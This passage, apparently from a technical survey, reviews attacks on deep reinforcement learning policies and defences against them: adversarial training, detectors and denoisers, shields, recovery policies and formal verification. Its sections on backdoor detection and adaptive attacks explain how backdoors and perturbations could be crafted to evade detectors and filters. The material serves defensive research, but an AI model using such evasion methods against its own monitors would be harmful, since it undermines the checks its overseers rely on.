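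Even that small shift is larger than the changes Zhang and colleagues tested on their DQN agents, which altered each pixel by at most one level, so the failure does not contradict their results. The defended policy's failure is still a bad sign, because the ordinary policy coped with the same shift. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training hardens a policy against fine-grained changes, which dominate computed attacks, but makes it more vulnerable to broad ones such as a change in brightness. Korkmaz measures these patterns in the images but does not test whether they explain the policies' behaviour.

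Zhang and colleagues' evidence that such training can preserve normal performance comes from different tests. Both papers use the games Pong and BankHeist, the SA-DQN method and an ordinary DQN baseline. But Zhang and colleagues measured returns on clean frames and under attacks within the ball, while Korkmaz applied natural changes and scored each policy against its own undisturbed return. A policy could keep its normal score, resist small attacks and still fail when the screen brightens, so both sets of results can be correct. The robot experiments share no test with Korkmaz's, and we can't infer from them how a camera-based policy would handle a tilted lens.

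Korkmaz concludes that the effort to make policies robust has been misdirected, but two games are too few to support so broad a claim, and the ordinary policies were hardly robust either. Still, the results give designers a good reason to test a defended policy on the changes in camera input it will encounter, since a certificate for the ε-ball does not cover them.

### Attacks that make the task unsolvable

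A policy learns from an attack only if it can still earn some reward. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, even a completely false observation may do little lasting harm, because the agent can correct its course a few steps later. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route is nearly as good, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge. But if the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent gets no useful feedback and may learn to stay away from the goal.

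Weakening the attack everywhere would make the bridge passable, but the agent would then learn little from attacks on open ground. Nakanishi and colleagues had a related problem when they trained VALT-SOFT on Ant with false observations at every step: the agent became so pessimistic that training failed. They found that an equal mix of true and false observations generally worked well. Andam and colleagues raise the attack strength ε gradually, which helps the agent early in training, but the final strength is still the same on the bridge as on open ground.

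Schott and colleagues' reward-preserving attacks, published in January 2026, adjust the strength to the situation. An attack is permissible in state s, after action a, if

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

The three Q values are the returns that the best possible policy could achieve under the attack in question, under the strongest attack in the permitted range, and with no attack. The designer sets α between 0 and 1. If the return is 100 with no attack and 20 under the strongest attack, and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. A strong attack on open ground might leave 90, which meets this limit, but on the bridge it might leave only 25, so the attacker has to weaken it.

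The value of α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Suppose a detour has a nominal return of 90 and a worst case of 40. With α = 0.6, the minimum return is 70 on the detour and 68 on the bridge, so the detour is better if attacks reduce both routes to their minimum. In general, the agent switches when the gain in the worst case exceeds the nominal loss multiplied by α/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in this example. In a small grid world, conventional robust planning avoided the path to the goal, while the reward-preserving version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

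For a neural network, the best possible policy is unknown, so the method instead measures what a slightly older copy of the agent can achieve. An existing gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation. An extra network estimates the return at 40 candidate strengths, and the method picks the largest that preserves the required share of the return. Solvability therefore depends on the accuracy of these estimates. The method then draws the actual strength at random, with 99% of draws below this limit. With the distribution Schott and colleagues use, the average draw is only about a fifth of the limit, so most training attacks are much milder than the definition allows.

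Schott and colleagues tested the method only on HalfCheetah and only with false observations. They trained an SAC agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million with attacks, using three random seeds. The baselines were the same agent trained at a constant attack strength and at strengths drawn uniformly at random.

Agents trained against a constant attack strength did well near that strength and worse elsewhere. Training with strengths drawn uniformly gave broader protection. In the main comparison, the reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 earned more reward than either baseline at every attack strength, and also without an attack. In tests with other attacks, some baselines did slightly better at particular strengths but worse in normal conditions or under stronger attacks. The results appear as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

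These tests were fairly gentle. Schott and colleagues used random and gradient-based attacks but no learned adversary, and they did not compare their method with SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA or WocaR-RL. In their detailed tests, the overall distance between the true and false observations was at most 0.2. Nakanishi and colleagues allowed each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings to change by up to 0.15, which can add up to an overall distance of about 0.62. If both teams scaled the readings in the same way, the strongest attacks in Nakanishi and colleagues' comparison were about three times as large.

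### Reusing ordinary experience, and a harder test

Advis, Andam and colleagues' method, uses attack-free episodes to estimate how a policy would perform under attack. It bounds how far false observations could shift the policy's action probabilities, then weights each recorded episode by how likely its actions would have been under the worst shift. For example, if an attack would halve the probability of each of three good actions, that sequence gets one-eighth of its usual weight. The training loss either rewards a high estimated return under attack or penalises a shortfall from the normal return.

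The method needs no adversary or extra network, but its estimates become unreliable over long episodes. If each action is 90% as likely under attack, a sequence of 100 actions has a weight of about 0.00003. Andam and colleagues therefore work with short stretches of each episode, use more stable averages and raise ε gradually. With similar batch sizes on HalfCheetah, training took about 1.4 times as long as with ordinary PPO, compared with 1.9 times for the smoothness penalty and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA.

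One study tested six defences against 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier work had used 30 to 200. An attack needs to be tuned to the defence it targets. Among 432 configurations of one attack, the strongest 5% against one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. A new defence can therefore appear strong only because its testers copied attack settings from an earlier paper.

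All six agents trained with PPO for 2 million steps, under the same values of ε as in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests. Each cell again gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any attacker.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
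| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Some defences did far worse in Andam and colleagues' tests than in Nakanishi and colleagues' earlier comparison. WocaR-RL's lowest return on Walker2d was 185 instead of 3,791, and ATLA's on HalfCheetah was 343 instead of 3,504. The larger set of attackers may be responsible, but Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code and used small networks. They tested ATLA without the smoothness penalty that Nakanishi and colleagues had added on HalfCheetah, so part of its earlier robustness may have come from that penalty.

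Advis had the best worst case in all three tasks. Its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 83 points, with standard deviations above 500, so the two were effectively level. On Hopper it had the lowest normal return of the six methods. The comparison has no undefended PPO agent, so the full loss of performance from each defence can't be calculated. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings by testing against the same attackers, so all the worst-case figures may be slightly too high.

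The lowest return over thousands of attackers is a severe standard, since a real attacker may not find the best configuration. Andam and colleagues therefore averaged each agent's results over the strongest 1% to 10% of attackers as well. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis did best throughout this range. On Walker2d, it did best only up to the strongest 2%, and the smoothness penalty did better when more attackers were included. The choice on Walker2d therefore depends on how capable an attacker the operator expects.

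## Defences that act while the system runs

Some defences surround a trained policy with extra components that inspect or alter its inputs and outputs. Engineers can add these defences without retraining the policy, unlike those built in during training, which change only its weights. But the extra components also run when nothing is wrong, so their mistakes become part of the system's normal behaviour.

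### One observation, five components

Suppose a walking robot has all of these components. At each step, a detector checks whether the latest observation looks normal. If it doesn't, a denoiser replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one. The policy then proposes an action, and a shield replaces that action if it would break a written safety rule. If the robot still comes close to falling, a backup policy takes control until the robot is stable again.

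| Component | What it receives | What it changes | How it can harm a healthy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Recent observations | Nothing itself, but it triggers the denoiser | A false alarm sends a true observation for repair |
| Denoiser | The suspect observation and earlier ones | What the policy sees | It reconstructs the wrong state |
| Policy | The original or repaired observation | The proposed action | It acts correctly for a state the robot is not in |
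| Shield | The observation and the proposed action | A single action | It overrides a good action |
| Backup policy | The current state, once the robot is in trouble | Every action until the robot is stable | It fails where the main policy would have coped |

Errors can pass from one component to the next. A bad repair misleads both the policy and the shield if the shield reads the repaired observation, but an attacker can mislead the shield directly if it reads the original one. Testing one component alone cannot show how its errors affect the others.

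In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) list what tests of run-time defences should measure: false alarms, missed attacks, delay, recovery after an attack begins, resistance to attackers who adapt, and how interventions such as emergency stops affect traffic. They found no defence tested on a real vehicle.

### Detecting and repairing false observations

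Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, built a detector and a denoiser for simulated robots. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence of observations into a few numbers and then tries to reproduce the sequence from them. It learns from recordings of normal operation, so it should reproduce normal observations well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when

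‖o − o′‖∞ > C

where o is the latest observation, o′ is the network's reproduction of it and C is a threshold. If C is 0.1 and a joint reading of 0.50 comes back as 0.35, the error of 0.15 triggers the alarm, even if every other reading matches.

The denoiser is a similar network that learns to turn altered observations back into the originals. To train it, Xiong and colleagues applied two gradient attacks to the recordings. One alters observations to change the policy's action as much as possible, and the other to make the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value. No robot had to operate under attack to produce the training data, which would be an advantage with physical machines.

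They then tested the defence against both earlier attacks, as well as a learned adversary and a planner that steers the robot towards a harmful sequence of actions. The policies came from PPO and TD3, an actor-critic method whose policy outputs one definite action. The table gives the lowest return across the four attacks, with adversarially trained ATLA policies for comparison.

| Task | TD3, undefended | TD3, defended | PPO, undefended | PPO, defended | ATLA |
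|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2,219 | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | 187 | 4,005 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,017 | 8,174 | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −893 | 2,137 | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 420 | 4,042 | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

The defence raised the worst result in every row and beat ATLA in five of the ten comparisons, but it did much worse than ATLA on Ant. None of these attacks took the defence into account.

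Without an attack, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original return. The least accurate detector raised false alarms on 5% of normal observations. These alarms probably did little harm because the denoiser had also trained on normal observations and usually returned them almost unchanged.

False alarms can be more frequent during an attack, when only some observations are altered. For the PPO policy on Hopper, the detector missed almost none of the observations altered by the largest-change attack, but its reported score implies that about three in ten alarms were false.

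The detector measures how unusual an observation is, so it may also flag true observations that are unusual. If a robot slips on ice, its body may tilt in a way that never occurred in the recordings. The detector could raise an alarm, and the denoiser could replace the true tilt with a more ordinary one just when the policy needs to react. Xiong and colleagues tested undisturbed robots and robots under attack, but not robots in physical trouble such as a slip. Even with accurate alarms, the value of a denoiser depends on how often attacks occur.

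### Averaging three filters

A defence can also do without a detector and filter every observation. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass each observation through three filters and average the results:

ŝ = ⅓ (s_noise + s_autoencoder + s_PCA)

The first filter adds a little random noise, which may disrupt a carefully computed perturbation. The second is an autoencoder trained on normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the variation along the directions in which normal observations vary most.

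The filters were tested on a DQN agent that changes lanes and speed in a simple driving simulator. The attacker used the gradient sign method. Each result is an average over 100 episodes, and the third row shows the best single filter for each measure.

| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 3% | 11.93 | 1% |
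| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 50% | 2.90 | 69% |
| Attack, best single filter | 7.15 | 24% | 8.07 | 39% |
| Attack, all three averaged | 18.38 | 9% | 11.49 | 2% |

The average did far better than any one filter, perhaps because the filters make different errors that partly cancel. Mohan and colleagues did not test pairs of filters, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

They also did not test the filters without an attack. On the highway, the filtered agent under attack earned 12 points less than the undisturbed agent. They attribute the gap to the continuing attack, but some of it could come from the filters blurring the positions of other cars. If so, the agent would also lose that part of its reward on every journey without an attack.

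Random noise alone cut the highway collision rate from 50% to 25%. This suggests the attack was fragile, since a perturbation that a little noise can disrupt is unlikely to be the worst one available.

### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

Mohan and colleagues' attacker computes the perturbation that most damages the policy's choice π(ŝ). With a filter F in place, the system instead chooses π(F(ŝ)). Because the attacker optimised its perturbation for the unfiltered system, a low success rate is weak evidence of how hard the filtered system is to attack.

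An adaptive attack instead uses the gradient of the whole combination π(F(ŝ)), which would be easy against the three filters. The PCA filter passes any perturbation within the directions it keeps. The noise filter does not remove perturbations, and the attacker can compute gradients through the autoencoder as through any other network. An attacker who knows the filters can therefore look for perturbations that survive the averaging. A defence that has faced only attacks designed for the undefended policy is untested for security purposes. Andam and colleagues' finding that the strongest attack settings differ from one defence to another supports this conclusion.

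Xiong and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker knew the detector and the denoiser, and tried to harm the policy through the denoiser while keeping the detector's error low. In the worst case, on Ant with TD3, the return fell by a further 28%. They conclude that the defence performs reasonably under adaptive attack.

The detailed results are less reassuring, because in 23 of the 40 comparisons the policy earned more under the adaptive attack than under the original one. On Hopper with TD3, one return rose by 63%, from 2,219 to about 3,620, exceeding the 3,506 that the defended policy earned with no attack. An attacker who knows about a defence can always reuse the original attack, so the best adaptive attack is never weaker than the original. These increases therefore show that the search for a better attack failed.

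Xiong and colleagues attribute the attacker's difficulty to the randomness in their networks and the need to fool the detector and the denoiser at once. Attackers can often reduce the effect of randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. The second difficulty may come partly from the attack's design. The denoiser runs only when the detector flags an observation, so an attacker who evades the detector has no reason to optimise the perturbation against the denoiser, and one who wants to exploit the denoiser must trigger the detector. A stronger test would try these two attacks separately and report the result that is worse for the defence.

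### Detecting a backdoor step by step

Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor, so Guo and Huang (*PolicyGuard*, 2026) try to catch the harmful behaviour as it happens. Their method needs only the agent's observations and actions, not its weights.

First, they record 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in an environment without triggers and fit a Gaussian process to them. This is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is low for cases similar to the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. In the simplest case, with one recorded example z and a similarity k(x, z) between 0 and 1, it is

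U(x) = 1 − k(x, z)²

If a new observation-action pair has a similarity of 0.9 to the example, its uncertainty is 0.19, and if the similarity is 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.99. PolicyGuard treats high uncertainty as a sign that a trigger has activated the backdoor.

The model works on complete episodes, but an alarm has to come before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore completes the steps so far with endings from recorded normal episodes. It computes the uncertainty of the current step for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. Detection worked best with more than 64 endings.

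Guo and Huang tested their detector on three Atari games, where the trigger is a small patch in the image, and four two-player games, where it is a sequence of moves by the opponent. They report the probability that a triggered step scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.856 for image triggers and 0.859 for opponents' moves. STRIP, an earlier detector, did better on image triggers, with 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities.

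PolicyGuard had a clearer advantage when the attacker wrote the backdoor as an if-statement that switches to a harmful policy, rather than training it into the network. STRIP did no better than guessing against these backdoors, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878. SHINE, which has to wait for the end of the episode, scored 0.826 and 0.810.

These scores are still too low for an alarm that stops a machine. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. If 10 steps in 1,000 are triggered, it would raise about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. PolicyGuard has more chances to detect a trigger that lasts for several steps, but this doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

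Guo and Huang prove that the uncertainty of normal steps shrinks towards zero as the recordings grow, provided that the steps in use resemble the recorded ones. Disturbances such as wind or a worn motor would break that condition. When Guo and Huang added random noise with a magnitude above 0.2 to the observations, detection became much less accurate.

They also tested an adaptive attacker in two of the two-player games. The attacker knew the Gaussian process and chose harmful actions by adding noise to the agent's normal ones until their uncertainty matched that of ordinary steps, about 0.035. It then tried to train the agent to perform these actions when the trigger appeared. The backdoor failed with 20% of the training data poisoned, the usual share, and also with 40%. It worked with more poisoning, but the agent played worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal.

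Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot combine an effective backdoor, normal performance and stealth. The adaptive test supports this only for backdoors that the agent has to learn, and it did not cover image triggers. An attacker who writes the backdoor as an if-statement can insert mild, hard-to-detect actions without any training. It is not known whether such actions would still make the agent lose the game.

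PolicyGuard also detects attacks without responding to them. The experiments measure how well it finds triggered steps, but not how the agent performs after a suspect action is blocked. A working system needs a safe action to replace the blocked one.

### Shields

A shield replaces an action that would break a safety rule with one that would not. For example, if an obstacle is on the left and the policy proposes a left turn, the shield might substitute a right turn. Designers write the rule in a formal language, usually linear temporal logic, which can express requirements on sequences of events, such as "at every step, no collision". A program then constructs the shield from the rule and a model of how the environment responds to actions.

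Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* why even a good policy may need a shield. They used PPO to train more than 250 agents for Particle World, where an agent crosses a plane to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and studied the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, but a formal verifier found inputs on which each would act unsafely. In a further test, collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield and zero with one.

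The shield overrode between 5.3% and 11% of the agents' actions. Even if both sets of percentages refer to actions, that is at least 17 overrides for every collision avoided. Avoiding one obstacle can take several overrides in a row, but some were probably needless. A needless override can reduce the agent's reward, because the shield chooses an action that satisfies the rule, which may not be the best safe action. Corsi and colleagues do not report how much reward the agents lost because of the overrides.

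The guarantee covers the policy and the shield together, but only if the rule, the model of the environment and the observations are correct. If an attacker makes an obstacle on the left appear to be on the right, the shield may block the safe turn and allow the turn into the obstacle.

### Switching the shield off where it is not needed

An ordinary shield checks every action, including the roughly 90% or more that it leaves unchanged. Corsi and colleagues built shields with 1,000 rules each. These made the system 31 to 40 times slower than the policy alone in Particle World, and 4.4 to 4.8 times slower in Mapless Navigation, where a simulated robot finds its way using local sensors. The slowdown would differ for other shields, but a control system has to respond within a fixed time, so a slow safety check can itself be a hazard.

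Verification-guided shielding does part of this work before deployment. A verifier divides the possible inputs into regions where it can prove the policy safe and regions where it cannot. During operation, the system checks which region the current input falls in and runs the shield only if the policy was not proved safe there.

Particle World had about 60,000 such unsafe regions, which could have made the lookup slow too, so Corsi and colleagues merged neighbouring regions into larger ones. Merging marks some safe inputs as unsafe, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but it never marks an unsafe input as safe. The formal verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy.

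| Task | Share of steps with the shield on | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

Run time fell by 41% to 65% in Particle World and by 21% to 71% in Mapless Navigation. One navigation policy needed the shield on only 1.3% of its steps but still took 1.6 times as long to run as it did without one. The shield itself should increase run time to only about 1.05 times as long, so most of the remaining slowdown probably comes from looking up the region.

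To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in Mapless Navigation and used random sampling to find the safe regions. The system therefore switches the shield off in regions where unsafe inputs are improbable but have not been proven impossible. This task has the lowest runtime overhead, but also the weaker guarantee. In Particle World, the guarantee is formal, but the system is still at least 13 times slower than the unprotected policy.

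The map of safe regions applies to one fixed policy, so retraining the policy or adding an online correction to its actions makes the map invalid until someone runs the verifier again. False observations are no more dangerous with the guided shield than with a full one, since a full shield would also approve the policy's action in a region that the verifier proved safe.

### Backup policies that fail, and what the main policy learns from them

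A shield replaces a single action, while a backup or recovery policy takes over until the system is safe again. Such a policy can also protect a robot from damaging falls while it is still learning. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied this on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1. The safe region depends on the height and tilt of the robot's body. When the robot leaves this region, a separately trained recovery policy tries to return it to an upright stance.

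Starting from states in which a trained main policy had left the safe region, the recovery policy succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases on HalfCheetah and Go1, but in only 70% to 91% on Ant. Designers usually draw the safe region cautiously, so recovery starts far more often than the robot would have fallen. A handover reduces falls only if the robot falls less often under the recovery policy than it would have under the main policy from the same states.

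Interventions also distort learning. PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions it learns from. Suppose the main policy leans the robot too far left and the recovery policy steps right to save it. If the training program records the step to the right as the main policy's action, it updates the main policy based on a choice that the recovery policy made.

The usual correction weights each action by how probable it is under the two policies. This fails for a recovery policy that always gives the same action in the same state, because such a policy has no probability density to use in the calculation. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update instead:

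∇J = E [ Σₜ 1(sₜ ∈ R) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · G ]

Here R is the safe region, and 1(sₜ ∈ R) is 1 when the state is in R and 0 otherwise. G is the return of the whole episode, including the part the recovery policy controlled. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the formula gives the correct gradient for the two policies working together. It does not give the gradient for the main policy alone, so the main policy can still learn to depend on the recovery policy. On Go1, the recovery policy was still in control for about 5% of steps at the end of training.

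SafeExplorer adds two further components. One calculates more accurate values for the states in which recovery begins. The other trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. The table compares total falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Recovery RL and Safe Legged are earlier methods that Daneshmand and colleagues adapted to PPO. CPO limits falls through a constraint on training rather than a recovery policy.

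| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Final reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Safe Legged | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

On Ant, the two earlier recovery methods led to more falls than PPO with no recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the robot keeps entering unsafe states, the recovery keeps failing, and the main policy never learns to avoid those states. SafeExplorer broke this cycle, and when they switched off the recovery policy after training, its Ant policy still scored 3,124, compared with 299 for ordinary PPO.

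Correcting the gradient was not enough by itself. On HalfCheetah, the version with only that change earned the lowest reward of all the versions tested. Selective imitation made the largest difference on Ant, where it raised the reward by 2,524. The experiments thus support the full method more strongly than they support the view that biased updates were the main problem.

The reduction in falls is also smaller when the total includes falls from training the recovery policy. SafeExplorer then had 21 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, rather than 255 times fewer. The reduction dropped from 21 times to 2.8 times on Go1, and from 43 times to 2 times on Ant. Reusing one recovery policy for several training runs would spread those falls across them.

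On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the main policy from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training. For a robot already in use, that test should start from the states in which its main policy has difficulty.

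## Proving what a policy does under bounded disturbances

Corsi and colleagues' verifier found unsafe actions that 100 random trials had missed. A proof covers every input in a chosen set, including those that never occur in a test. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes formal verification as trying to prove that an existing program meets a written specification. For a neural network policy, the easiest specification to check concerns a single decision. A proof about a whole run is much harder, because it must also account for how the environment responds.

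### One decision

Let f be the policy network, X a set of inputs, such as every observation within ε of one sensor reading, and Y the set of outputs that count as unsafe. A verifier checks whether any x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains all the readings that sensor noise could produce, and the output is unsafe if "forward" scores higher than both "left" and "right". This check doesn't involve the environment, so engineers can use verifiers built for other neural networks, such as image classifiers.

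A very small network is enough to show how the methods differ. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, each of which applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

m = 2h₂ − h₁ − 0.4

The output m is a safety margin, and the action is safe if m is above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.7 and the margin is 0.7.

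Suppose each input may be wrong by up to ε = 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This calculation with interval bounds proves that the action is safe for the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

At ε = 0.15 the same calculation gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest x₁ + x₂ with the largest x₁ − x₂. These cannot occur together, because the smallest sum requires x₁ = 0.35 and the largest difference requires x₁ = 0.65.

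Interval bounds place the margin between −0.2 and 1.6, an over-approximation that contains every real output and some impossible ones. The policy is safe throughout X if this range contains no unsafe outputs, and unsafe for every input in X if it contains only unsafe outputs. Here the range contains both safe and unsafe outputs, so neither conclusion follows. Marzari and colleagues formally define a violation as only the case where the whole range is unsafe, so finding "no violation" in that sense does not prove the policy safe.

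One remedy is to divide the box into smaller ones and bound each separately. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5, and then the lower half at 0.425, completes the proof:

| Range of x₁ | Smallest x₁ + x₂ | Largest x₁ − x₂ | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 (whole box) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.425 to 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
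| 0.35 to 0.425 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.025 |

The upper half needs no further splitting, and the two quarters of the lower half are both safe. The choice of input to split matters, because splitting x₂ at 0.2 would have left one half with a guaranteed margin of −0.2, no better than before.

### Solving constraints

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its successor Marabou determine exactly whether a policy is safe for every input in X. They treat the network as equations and inequalities, add the condition that the output is unsafe, and search for values that satisfy all of these constraints. A solution gives an input on which the policy fails. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the policy is safe throughout X.

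The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either active, with output equal to its input, or inactive, with output zero. Once the solver fixes which neurons are active, the remaining constraints are linear and a standard method can solve them quickly. In the small network at ε = 0.15, if both neurons are active, the margin is x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.1. The second neuron cannot be inactive, because x₁ + x₂ is always positive. The first reaches zero only at the corner where both inputs are 0.35, and the margin there is 1.0. No case allows an unsafe output, so the proof is complete. At ε = 0.2, the solver would find a failure such as the input (0.3, 0), where the margin is −0.1.

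With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases. Reluplex and Marabou avoid many of them by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when the search requires it, but the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues recommend constraint solvers mainly for debugging, where a specific failing input is most useful.

### Propagating bounds

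α,β-CROWN is a verifier that improves on interval bounds by keeping track of how the neurons depend on the same inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it replaces each ReLU with a pair of straight lines, one below the function and one above it. If a neuron's input y lies between l and u, and l is negative while u is positive, the lines are

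αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u (y − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If y is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing and both lines equal y, and if y is never positive, both are zero. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs that is never above the true output. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate.

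In the small network at ε = 0.15, neither neuron's input is ever negative, so both lines are exact. The method gives the true minimum of 0.1 without any splitting. At ε = 0.16, x₁ − x₂ can range from −0.02 to 0.62, and the upper line for the first neuron is 0.969 (x₁ − x₂ + 0.02). Substituting it gives

m ≥ 1.031 x₁ + 2.969 x₂ − 0.419

which is at least 0.05 over the box. The true minimum is 0.06, while interval bounds give −0.26.

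α,β-CROWN begins with a gradient attack, since one failing input settles the matter at once. If the attack fails, the verifier propagates bounds through the network once, and if that is inconclusive, it starts to split the inputs. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither. An inconclusive result is not a sign of danger, because the policy may be perfectly safe and the bounds merely too loose.

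Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on aircraft collision avoidance and on small policies for tasks such as cart-pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Many verifiers performed similarly on collision avoidance. On the other tasks, bound propagation consistently did better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. This makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, where engineers may want to check the same policy at thousands of states.

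### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

A verifier that finds a decision to be sensitive to small errors gives the agent no advice on what to do instead, yet the agent has to act at every step. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, works with a DQN policy. When the agent receives an observation ŝ that may be false, the true state s lies somewhere in the ball B(ŝ) around it. CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value over that ball,

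Q_low(ŝ, a) ≤ min over s ∈ B(ŝ) of Q(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest bound. The ball can have a different width for each input, so a precise sensor and a poor one need not share the same ε.

Suppose "left" is worth 5.0 at the observed state but could be worth between 2.0 and 5.5 within the ball, while "right" is worth 4.6 and could be worth between 4.0 and 5.2. An ordinary DQN agent goes left, but CARRL goes right. CARRL also certifies that, at the true state, the chosen action is worth at most 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5 less than the best one.

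*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) tested the method, CARRL, on a version of cart-pole with at most 200 steps. An attacker that altered each observation by up to 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's return from 200 to 105. For the pole's angle, that is 0.075 radians, more than a third of the lean that ends the episode. CARRL restored the return to 200 when it allowed for errors of up to 0.1. Using a network with two layers of four neurons, each decision took 0.68 milliseconds with CARRL and 0.24 without it.

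Everett and colleagues tested CARRL with a gradient sign attack on the ordinary agent's choice, not an attack designed against CARRL's own rule, so the restored score of 200 is not a worst-case result. The certificate holds for every attack within the ball, but it concerns the network's value estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct. It is also weak over a whole episode. Even with perfect estimates, losses of up to 1.5 per step can add up to 1.5 / (1 − γ), or 150 when γ is 0.99, which is too large to be a useful limit when the best action is worth only 5.5.

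Too much caution can also stop the agent from doing its task. In a simulation where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a pedestrian, CARRL reduced collisions and raised the reward when it allowed for moderate errors in the pedestrian's position. When it allowed for very large errors, the agent ran away and never reached its goal. This was partly because the bounds were loose. For one action and a large range of possible errors, the guaranteed lower bound on the value was 0.16, while the lowest value found by sampling was 0.3. Evasive manoeuvres could also take the agent into situations that were rare in training, where the value estimates are less reliable.

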